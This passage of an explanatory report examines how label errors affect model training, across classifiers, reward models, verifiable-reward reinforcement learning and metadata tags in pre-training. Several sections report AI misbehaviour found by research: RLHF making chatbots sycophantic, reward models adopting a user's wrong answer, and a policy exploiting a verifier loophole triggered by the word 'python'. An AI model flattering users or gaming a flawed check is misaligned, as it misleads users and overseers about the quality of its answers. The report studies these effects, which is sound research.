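This may be why results on human errors are so uneven. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that this loss raised accuracy from 61.8% to 75.3% on the noisiest human labels for small photographs in ten categories. With 100 categories, many of them similar, it raised accuracy on human labels only from 49.7% to 51.6%. On the same photographs with artificial errors at a rate of 40%, it raised accuracy by 16 points. Jiang and colleagues found a similar contrast with their method, MentorMix, which gives more weight to examples whose labels the network fits easily. For networks trained from scratch on the 100 categories, MentorMix raised the average best accuracy from 58.3% to 70.9% with random errors, but only from 64.9% to 67.0% with web errors.

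Methods that try to pick out the wrong labels have the same weakness. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which selects the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. DivideMix uses the loss to split the data into probably clean and probably wrong labels. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced label errors by blurring or otherwise damaging the inputs and letting a group of classifiers label the result. With these errors, Co-Teaching and DivideMix failed in ways that didn't appear when a similar number of errors came from weak labellers. People are most likely to confuse categories within the same broad group, but *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that its automatic check found only 28% of these errors, compared with 54% of human errors that crossed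 groups.

Jiang and Yang's simplest advice is to start from a model already trained on clean data. When the car pictures had random label errors, this raised the average best accuracy from 53.8% to 70.0%. It would probably help the boiler company too, since a language model trained on a wide range of text can already recognise descriptions of emergencies to some extent.

These methods would not correct the labels on the "no rush" messages, because they detect a wrong label by its conflict with the others. Of the 100 urgent messages with that phrase, 60 have the wrong label and 40 the right one, so the right labels look out of place. A robust method could well treat those 40 as errors and give them less weight. The company would have to find the bad labelling habit, fix the guideline and label the messages again.

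## How errors in human feedback and reference answers affect language models

Suppose the boiler company also wants a chatbot to reply to customers, so its annotators now compare replies or write reference answers instead of marking messages urgent. A mistaken comparison affects the chatbot only through the reward model, while a wrong reference answer directly determines which of the chatbot's attempts are rewarded.

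### How flipped preferences shrink the reward gap

One reply to the boiler message offers a same-day visit, and another explains at length what E4 means. The reward model gives them scores *r*₁ and *r*₂. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which sets the probability that a person prefers the first reply to σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂). The gap between the scores is therefore log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the share of people who prefer the first reply. If 90% prefer the visit, the gap is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20.

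If annotators click the wrong reply 20% of the time, the visit wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the comparisons, by the same arithmetic as for a classifier. The gap falls to log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ordinary reward model learns this smaller gap.

| True preference | True gap | Preference after 20% flips | Learned gap |
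|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74.0% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 79.9% | 1.38 |

When 20% of preference labels are flipped, the better reply still gets the higher score, but the gap between two replies' scores cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This shrinks the largest gaps the most, so a dangerous reply, such as one that tells a customer to open the boiler, may score only a little lower than one that is just unhelpful.

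The shrinkage affects the chatbot because reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the original model. At the best balance, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(gap/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 1, the true gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the same-day visit over the other reply by 9, but the learned gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. Reducing *β* to 0.48 restores the factor of 9 but doesn't correct the other pairs in the table. The pair with a 99% preference gets a factor of about 17 instead of 99, and the pair with a 60% preference gets a slightly larger factor than it should.

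Wang and colleagues measured the effect of flips by reversing 20% or 40% of the labels in two public datasets, HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). A small chatbot wrote 20 answers to each request, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. GPT-5 then judged whether this answer was better than the chatbot's ordinary one. A win rate of 50% means the reward model's choices were no better than the ordinary answers. The corrected version uses a loss that allows for flips.

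| Chatbot and data | Ordinary, no added flips | Ordinary, 20% | Ordinary, 40% | Corrected, no added flips | Corrected, 20% | Corrected, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HH | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3B, TL;DR | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 1.7B, HH | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

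Flipping an additional 20% of the preference labels lowered the ordinary reward model's performance by 2 to 8 percentage points. Flipping an additional 40% lowered it by 10 to 20 points, and in one case the reward model's choices became worse than ordinary answers. Picking the best of 20 answers depends only on the order of their scores, which in theory flips don't change. The drop is therefore probably because flips weaken the signal, which makes the order harder to learn from a limited number of comparisons.

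The corrected loss uses the reward model's probability *P* for a reply to calculate how often annotators would choose that reply after flips at a rate *η*, then compares the result with the labels. Nobody knows *η* for a real dataset, so Wang and colleagues recommend a value high enough to cover the likely noise. Their theory assumes that error-free annotators would all choose the same reply. If people really disagree, a high guess for *η* removes that disagreement from the model's estimate. For example, when the visit wins 74% of comparisons and the company assumes 30% flips, the best fit is *P* = 100%, even though one person in ten prefers the other reply.

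### How noisy preference datasets are

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) published estimates for several widely used datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. HelpSteer contains people's ratings of single replies on a scale from 0 to 4. HH-RLHF is the collection that HH comes from. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

| Dataset | Labels examined | Labels flagged | Estimated noise |
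|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Cleanlab may flag a label because the annotator made a mistake or had an unusual but reasonable preference, or because the model predicted people's preferences poorly. Pan and colleagues don't describe having people check the flagged labels, so the estimates don't separate error from disagreement.

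The 47.77% estimate for SHP is especially hard to interpret, because a model that had learned nothing about people's preferences would conflict with roughly half of the labels. The figure may reflect the model's weakness more than the voters' carelessness. The format of the data may also explain part of the contrast with HelpSteer. Pan and colleagues study reward models that score each reply by itself, which suits HelpSteer's ratings, but HH-RLHF and SHP record only which of two replies people preferred. If the check treated every preferred reply as good and every rejected one as bad, a mediocre reply that beat a terrible one would look mislabelled.

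Other estimates are lower or vaguer. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%, and Wang and colleagues cite a usual range of 20% to 40% for real preference data. The boiler company can't learn from any of these figures what share of comparisons a careful annotator would reverse. The estimate mentioned earlier, that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets, suggests that the share could be much smaller.

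Im and Li separate error from uncertainty in their theory. In their first model, annotators flip every label with the same probability. In the second, annotators are less certain about close pairs, and the probability of choosing the better reply is σ(gap/*ω*), where a larger *ω* means more uncertainty. The two can look almost identical in practice. With *ω* = 2, a true preference of 90% becomes 75% and one of 60% becomes 55%, while 20% flips give 74% and 56%. They differ clearly on obvious pairs, where a true preference of 99.9% becomes about 97% under uncertainty but 80% under flips. The boiler company could therefore include a few pairs in which one reply is plainly dangerous, since annotators who choose that reply one time in five are making mistakes.

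Im and Li also prove that a trained model can rank new pairs almost perfectly until the flip rate comes close to half, provided that good and bad replies are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples. When the replies are harder to tell apart, the model needs far more data.

Real errors are probably more common in some pairs of replies than in others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two examples. In the first, a user asks to move a meeting to 10 a.m. and one reply moves it to 2 p.m., so annotators will nearly always agree. In the second, one reply gives practical help and the other gives comfort. The paper acknowledges that neither quality always matters more, but it still treats the practical reply as correct and a preference for comfort as noise. A correction based on that choice would train the reward model to favour practical replies even for people who want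 comfort.

Where an agreed answer does exist, the paper's results show that estimating noise separately for each item helps. The researchers made some labels in HelpSteer more likely to flip than others and kept 5% of the labelled data clean. An ordinary reward model trained on the noisy labels predicted clean test labels worse than a constant guess of the average, with an *R*² of −0.19 (a perfect score is 1, and the constant guess scores 0). Correcting for a single average noise rate raised the score to 0.10, and estimating a rate for each item raised it to 0.34. The method needed the clean labels because it is generally impossible to tell from noisy labels alone how the noise varies.

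### Why a shared bias does more harm than random flips

Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, but a bias that annotators share can reverse a preference. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a short, accurate reply to a long, vague one if they judged only the content, which is a score gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If annotators' bias towards length adds 0.6 to the long reply's score, the gap becomes −0.19, and the short reply wins only 45% of comparisons. As with systematic errors in class labels, collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the bias.

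Reinforcement learning then makes the bias larger, because it trains the chatbot to produce whatever scores well. Suppose each extra sentence is worth 0.1 points to annotators. When two equally good replies differ by two sentences, the longer one wins 55% of the time, which few people would notice in the data. If the reward model applies the same rule to much longer replies, a chatbot that adds 20 sentences gains 2 points, as large as the gap between two replies when people prefer one of them 88% of the time. A random flip on one pair doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't teach the reward model a rule that the chatbot can use elsewhere.

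There is good evidence that human feedback can bias models towards longer replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which annotators chose longer replies disproportionately often, and other research in which training turned a slight preference for length into a much larger one. This bias is hard to remove because people sometimes want a longer reply. In another experiment the paper cites, two methods of reducing the influence of length both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. Its failure rate more than doubled on requests where annotators favoured the longer answer.

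Flattery can bias labels in a similar way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how this bias enters a Bradley–Terry reward model and determines whether training makes the chatbot more agreeable. Balancing users' views on each topic doesn't remove the bias. If half of the users support a policy and half oppose it, annotators who favour agreement will reward support in the first group and opposition in the second, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly. The paper suggests that the bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies. For example, a customer who writes "I'm sure it's only low pressure" might well rate a reply that agrees more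 highly.

Reward models can favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions, adding a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. On questions they had judged correctly, the models switched to the user's wrong answer between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Altering the models' internal calculations to remove this tendency often lowered the rate, but raised one model's rate on mathematics from 76% to 89%. The test doesn't show how much of the tendency came from human labels.

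Written guidance may not prevent the bias either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between replies using principles that explicitly discouraged flattery. The researchers fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each listed behaviour, and the weight for flattery was positive, so flattery raised a reply's score. Because the weights were visible, the researchers could require this one to be zero or negative, which made the scores less sensitive to users' opinions. This remedy works only for biases included in the list of behaviours.

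### When the automatic check makes mistakes

A verifiable reward doesn't depend on an annotator's taste, but the check behind it can still be wrong. It can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how these mistakes affect a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

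GRPO has the model attempt a question several times, then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successes then score +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. Training makes attempts like the successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely.

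With an imperfect check, some correct attempts land among the failures and some wrong ones among the successes. Rad and colleagues summarise the result in one number:

*J* = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A check that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.7. A correct attempt then earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average, and dividing by the standard deviation *s* gives an advantage of *J*/*s*. If *p* is the share of the model's attempts at a question that are wrong, their theory says that *p* changes at a rate of

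−*k* × (*J*/*s*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *k* is the learning rate. Everything except *J* is positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. When *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer. When *J* is zero, the model drifts without systematic improvement, and when *J* is negative, wrong answers take over.

As long as *J* is positive, a lower value slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Rad and colleagues roughly estimate that training with a *J* of 0.5 takes twice as many steps as training with a perfect check.

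The researchers tested the theory on a language model with 3 billion weights, using 10,239 Python programming problems for training and 594 others for testing. The model attempted each training problem eight times. The researchers treated the software test results as correct, then flipped some of them at random, deciding separately for each attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

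| *J* | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Test problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the theory predicted. In the last row, a check only slightly worse than chance almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. Part of that fall may have come from the set-up, since the software gave no reward to replies over the length limit and a failing model may write longer replies.

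With the same *J* of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The formula may explain why, because it divides by *s*, the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model solves a problem 13% of the time, a check that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards most attempts, and *s* is 0.44. If the check instead accepts no wrong answers but rejects 70% of correct ones, *s* is 0.19, and correct attempts get more than twice the advantage.

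The experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim about the final result. Training lasted only two passes through the problems, and the noisier versions were still behind when it stopped. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether these versions would have caught up. Their theory also predicts the same end point only when training has no penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker signal leaves more wrong answers at that point.

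### When the reference answer is wrong

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained only on wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 random answers from the "wrong" set and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program hadn't recognised a correct answer written in a different format.

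They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, a program looked for matches, and GPT-5 judged whether answers in different formats were equivalent. The researchers checked samples of 100 by hand and found no errors by the judge in the last one. This process removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Some correct answers may have remained, because 40% of the answers in the first sample had been correct, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the true share were 16.4%. Any remaining correct answers would make the measured harm too small.

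Zhu and Kang trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights on the cleaned set of wrong answers and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. The model trained on wrong answers had 9.0% lower accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and 10.0% and 8.5% lower accuracy on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. This helps to explain the earlier claims, because a model can improve its score by learning the expected format even if it learns no mathematics from the answer key.

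The same model had generated the wrong answers, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, and it became more certain and tried fewer alternatives. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each test problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Smaller shares of wrong answers did less harm, but the researchers found no safe level. Average accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the reference answers were wrong. With half the answers wrong, the researchers tested five improved training methods. One was designed for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rate. All five scored 3.1% to 7.3% lower than ordinary training on correct answers.

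Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each with a reference query written in the database language SQL. The model writes its own query and earns a reward if the query returns the same result as the reference. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 training questions. One researcher proposed corrections and another verified them, and they disagreed about only two items. Of the 600 items, 372 (62%) needed correction.

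Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, once on the original 600 items and once on the corrected ones. Accuracy was between 5.7% and 12.1% lower with the original items. The test questions came from a different part of BIRD that another organisation had corrected, so a model couldn't gain simply by copying Zhu and Kang's habits. The training method designed for noisy rewards didn't consistently help here either. The main limit of this evidence is that it covers only mathematics and database queries, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

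### Whether the two findings conflict

Rad and colleagues found that training can succeed even when the check often makes mistakes, while Zhu and Kang found measurable harm when only 10% of reference answers were wrong. The results differ mainly because the mistakes in Rad and colleagues' experiment varied from one attempt to the next. Their check might reject a correct program once and accept it the next time, so the mistakes averaged out. A wrong reference answer causes the check to reject the correct answer every time.

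Suppose a customer paid £240 for three repairs, but the annotator typed £204 as the reference answer. The check will reject every correct attempt and accept the wrong ones that give £204. *J* for this question is then zero minus the share of wrong attempts that match the key, so it can't be positive.

| Reference answer and check | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | *J* for the question |
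|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, perfect check | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Right answer, 10% random mistakes each way | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer that the model never gives | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Wrong answer in 30% of wrong attempts | 0% | 30% | −0.3 |

Suppose that 90 of 100 questions are like the first row and 10 are like the last. The average *J* is 0.87. Random mistakes that produced the same average would make training take about 15% longer but not change the result. With wrong keys on 10 questions, training improves the model's answers to the other 90 and worsens its answers to those 10. On the question in the last row, more training makes the model give £204 more often, so a larger share of its wrong attempts match the key and *J* falls further below zero.

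The same calculation applies to BIRD. If each of the 372 faulty references rejected all correct queries and accepted 30% of wrong ones, the average *J* over the 600 questions would still be about 0.19. This assumption is rough, since some faulty references may accept correct queries, but the calculation shows how a dataset could look usable on average while most of its questions had a negative *J*.

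Rad and colleagues define *J* for each question separately, so their theory predicts this harm. The two papers conflict only if someone applies "rate, not fate" to an average over the dataset. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers, and that result is harder to reconcile with the theory. A model would seldom produce the chosen number, so *J* should be close to zero and training should have little effect. Instead, accuracy ended up between 6.7% and 27.8% below that of the untrained model. Rare matches may explain the drop. If one attempt in 16 happens to match, GRPO scores it +3.9, which strongly reinforces whatever odd reasoning produced the number. Neither paper tests this explanation.

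Other experiments also suggest that the pattern of mistakes matters more than their number. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites work by Plesner and colleagues, who made new random flips on each pass through the data and saw little damage at rates up to 15%. They noted, however, that real checks have lasting biases.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied such biases using checks that accepted wrong answers whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was the word "python". When it always worked, performance collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, the model learned much more slowly, but performance didn't collapse completely. When it worked half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. This is probably because correct answers earn more reward on average than wrong answers with the trigger, unless the trigger always works.

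A check with this kind of loophole can have a high *J* at the start, when few wrong answers contain the trigger. As the model learns to use the trigger, the check accepts more wrong answers and *J* falls towards zero. *J* measured before training can therefore overstate how reliable the check will be later. Incomplete software tests carry the same risk, because a program that exploits a missing test will pass every time.

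Reinforcement learning tolerates bad labels if the errors are random, vary between attempts and leave correct answers with an advantage. A wrong answer key meets none of these conditions. Corrections for label errors in classifiers are also hard to apply to reference answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that these corrections estimate how often one fixed class is mislabelled as another, such as "urgent" as "not urgent", whereas a wrong reference answer could be almost anything.

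The boiler company can look for wrong reference answers by having the model attempt each question many times. If the model keeps giving the same answer and the check keeps rejecting it, a person should find out whether the model or the reference answer is wrong. This won't reveal a wrong reference answer that matches the model's answer, because the model earns high rewards on those questions and they look easy. To find these errors, someone has to answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the reference answers.

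## How source tags and detailed descriptions help models learn

The annotations discussed so far serve as answers that a model learns to reproduce or that a grader compares with the model's output. Annotations can also help a model as inputs. In metadata conditioning, developers put a tag, such as a web address, in front of each document during pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

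*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with web pages about the Apple executive Tim Cook. One is a meme that reads "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and another is a biography. People interpret the two differently because they know the source of each, but ordinary pre-training removes that information.

### How a model learns with tags

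Suppose the boiler company trains a small language model on equal amounts of customer messages and repair manuals. The word "again" follows "Boiler showing E4" 60% of the time in customer messages and never in manuals. If the model has no other clue to the source, its best prediction for "again" is 30%, which is wrong for both. If each document starts with "Source: customer" or "Source: manual", the model can learn to predict 60% for customer messages and zero for manuals. The loss on "again" in a customer message then falls from −log(0.3), or 1.20, to −log(0.6), or 0.51.

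The model only has to read the tag, so training leaves the tag itself out of the loss. If *M* is the tag and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the document's tokens (words or pieces of words), the masked loss is

loss = −Σₜ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *M*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

This is the usual loss summed over the document's tokens, with the model predicting each one from the tag and all earlier tokens. In preliminary runs, Gao and colleagues found that including the tag's tokens in the loss made the model slightly worse.

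A model trained only on tagged documents does badly when the tags are missing, as they usually are when people use it. Gao and colleagues therefore used tagged documents for the first 90% of training and plain documents for the last 10%. Their model averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without tags and 50.3 for one trained with tags to the end. Mixing the plain documents in throughout training gave 56.4.

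### What the experiments found

These models had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. An untagged model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average score of 56.7, so the tags cut the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues also found gains for models with 600 million to 8 billion weights and on two other collections of web text. Changes on individual tests ranged from a gain of 5.2 points to a loss of 1.6, and the researchers trained each model only once. The tags also didn't make the finished model better at predicting untagged text, although the extra 80 billion tokens did.

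Surprisingly, the model again scored 56.7 when each web address was replaced with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", that was the same for every document from that site. The tags therefore only had to identify which documents came from the same site, without conveying what "wikipedia.org" means.

Meaningful addresses can also be used to steer the finished model. Accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 54.7% to 60.9% when questions began with the address of a trivia site, and fell to 53.6% when they began with the address of a forum known for offensive posts.

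In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared several kinds of tag. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, mixing in untagged documents throughout. A model given web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an untagged model trained on 100 billion. Topic labels, format labels and quality scores made no difference, and adding a quality score to the address removed the address's benefit. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' method of saving the untagged documents for last and found no gain, perhaps because their data, models and testing software were different from Gao's.

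*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) followed up using the same set-up with more detailed tags. This time quality scores also helped, but only when they were fine-grained. Training on 60 billion tokens again matched training on 100 billion. The table shows average test scores, which can't be compared across columns because the January study used different tests.

| Tag placed before the document | January 2025 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
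|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 56.7 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| Address replaced by a random string | 56.7 | – | – |
| Topic in a model's own words | 56.6 | – | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | – | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | – | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | – | – | 47.3 |
| Five tokens, the same for every document | – | – | 47.1 |

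### Why the studies disagree about topic labels

Topic labels helped in the January and November studies but not in the May study, most likely because the labels were different. In January and November, a language model wrote a short description of each document, such as "technology leader biography". In May, classifiers assigned each document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations. Across 100 billion tokens, each combination covers about 170 million tokens on average, so it gives little information about any one page. Fan and colleagues conclude that tags have to be fine-grained to speed up training.

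That can't be the whole explanation, because the two-digit quality scores ran from 25 to 50 and so had at most 26 values, far fewer than the 576 combinations that failed. The evidence against fixed topics is also weaker than it looks. Their November figures match their May figures on every individual test, so both sets probably come from the same single run.

The five identical tokens contain no information about the document, yet they produced a score only 0.2 points below those for detailed topics and quality scores. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens differed between good and poor documents, so the model may have used them to store its own estimate of document quality. Some of the benefit of ordinary tags could arise in the same way. So far, there is fair evidence that detailed topic labels help a little, but no good evidence that broad ones do. Gao and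 colleagues used about 1,500 hours of computing on graphics processors to write the detailed labels, about as much as training the model took, whereas web addresses are already included in the data.

Fan and colleagues also put tags at the end of documents and trained the model to predict them, which turns the metadata into a label. With detailed topics, the model again scored 47.3, but with two-digit quality scores its result dropped to 46.8, below the 47.1 it reached with three-level scores. The model predicted the detailed quality scores very accurately, and the researchers suspect that learning to do so drew training away from more useful skills.

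### Competing explanations of why tags help

One explanation is that tags help a model concentrate on the best sources. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with junk text. The junk text reduced the number of facts the models could store, but putting a special token in front of the biographies increased it. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a model can learn which sources are rich in knowledge and prioritise them, so a tag like "wikipedia.org" should help on real data. This fits the result with random strings, since the model doesn't need to recognise a source in advance.

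Gao and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is that tags help the model organise what it learns, whether or not some sources are better than others. Fan and colleagues found some support for this by training small classifiers to predict a document's topic, quality and author from models' internal activity. The classifiers did worst on the model trained without tags. But this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that gave priority to good sources might also represent quality more clearly.

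Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, explain why tags help in some situations and hurt in others. They divide the prediction of a continuation *y* from a prompt *x* into two parts:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σⱼ *P*(*y* | *x*, *j*) × *P*(*j* | *x*)

Here *j* is the source. The first part is what that source would write next, and the second is the probability that the prompt came from that source. Training with tags makes the first part easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the second, because the tag identifies the source. In the boiler example, a model that assigns a 90% probability to the prompt being a customer's message gives "again" a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. A model that can't distinguish customers' messages from manuals gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, even if it predicts customers' writing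 accurately.

To test this, Higuchi and colleagues generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules, and a tag could reveal one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the training sentences had tags. The researchers then gave each model the beginnings of sentences without tags and measured how often it completed them grammatically.

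| Choices revealed by the tag in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

After five symbols, the models trained with detailed tags almost always failed. After 25, they had enough clues to identify the grammar, and the models trained with partial tags did slightly better than the untagged model. Tags that revealed everything never gave a clear advantage. The average loss on untagged sentences was almost the same for all the models, much as Gao and colleagues had found with real text.

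The theory also fits a result in the May study, where web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when five worked examples came before each question, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when the question stood alone. Real text shows no collapse like the one with artificial grammars, probably because even a few ordinary words reveal something about their source. Still, many of the boiler company's messages are as short as "It's doing it again, please ring me", so if the company trains with tags, it would be wise to keep supplying them when the model is in use.

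### Tags for place

The right answer to some questions, such as when the school year starts, depends on the country. A model trained on all the answers may still give the same one everywhere. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether location tags help. They trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions that didn't mention a place, each with different correct answers in two countries. A model passed if changing the country given with the question shifted its preference toward the new country's answer.

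| Model size | Trained without tags | Trained with tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion weights | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Both models in each row were told the country during the test, so the difference comes from training. That difference is small compared with the effect of model size. The larger model without tags switched answers nearly three times as often as the smaller model with tags. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model once, so they couldn't measure how much the gain would vary between runs.

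In a separate test of how well the models predicted news articles, the web address alone helped almost as much as all three tags together. Addresses often contain a country ending such as ".jp" and also identify the newspaper. But tags couldn't make up for missing articles. When the researchers left one continent out of the training data, the model became worse at predicting news from there, with or without tags.

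### Tags in a large commercial model

In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the AI developer StepFun (2026) describes using tags on a far larger scale. The model has 196 billion weights, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Each training example began with a readable tag giving its type (such as code, book or web page), language, subject and source.

For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the tags as well as the documents. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the tag's tokens, the loss was

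full loss = −Σᵢ log *P*(*m*ᵢ | *m*₁, …, *m*ᵢ₋₁) + masked loss

StepFun then dropped the first term, assuming the model had by then learned to use the tags. Gao and colleagues' method differs because it never trained the model to predict the tags.

Step 3.5 Flash performs well, but its scores aren't evidence that tags work. In its controlled pre-training experiments, StepFun compared designs for attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, but didn't compare tagged with untagged training. The model's training loss isn't evidence either, because removing the tags from the loss changes which tokens are averaged. Still, StepFun found the earlier research convincing enough to use tags in a very expensive training run.

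### When a tag gives away the answer

A source tag indicates what kind of text the model should expect. A tag that reveals the correct answer is much riskier. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which means they trained them further on a narrower task, in this case multiple-choice questions. Every answer in the training data was correct, but the correct option was always marked "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)".

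When Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions. Models fine-tuned without the tags chose it on only 12% to 16%. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word had the same effect, and telling two of the models to ignore the tags hardly helped. When the questions had no tags, the tag-trained models answered 72% to 78% correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

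The risk that a model will use a tag as a shortcut depends on how reliably the tag predicts the answer. On a set of science questions, a model followed a misplaced tag 94.6% of the time if the tag had always been right in training, but 5.3% of the time if it had been right half the time. The boiler company's "escalated" field, which staff fill in after reading a message, carries this risk. "Source: web form" is safer, though it would also become a shortcut if nearly all messages from the form were urgent.

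### Detailed captions for image generators

An image generator learns to produce a picture from a caption. The caption has a similar role to a source tag, but it describes the picture's content. Captions from the web are often poor. A photograph of a leaking boiler might have the caption "Our kitchen last Tuesday", and the model then has to treat the red E4 on the display, the copper pipes and the puddle as chance details of kitchens. If the caption mentions them, the model can learn which words go with which parts of the picture.

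OpenAI made this approach well known in 2023 with DALL-E 3, an image generator trained mainly on detailed captions written by another model. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) cites later work on the generator Lumina-Image 2.0, in which more precise captions made training faster and had an effect similar to enlarging the model.

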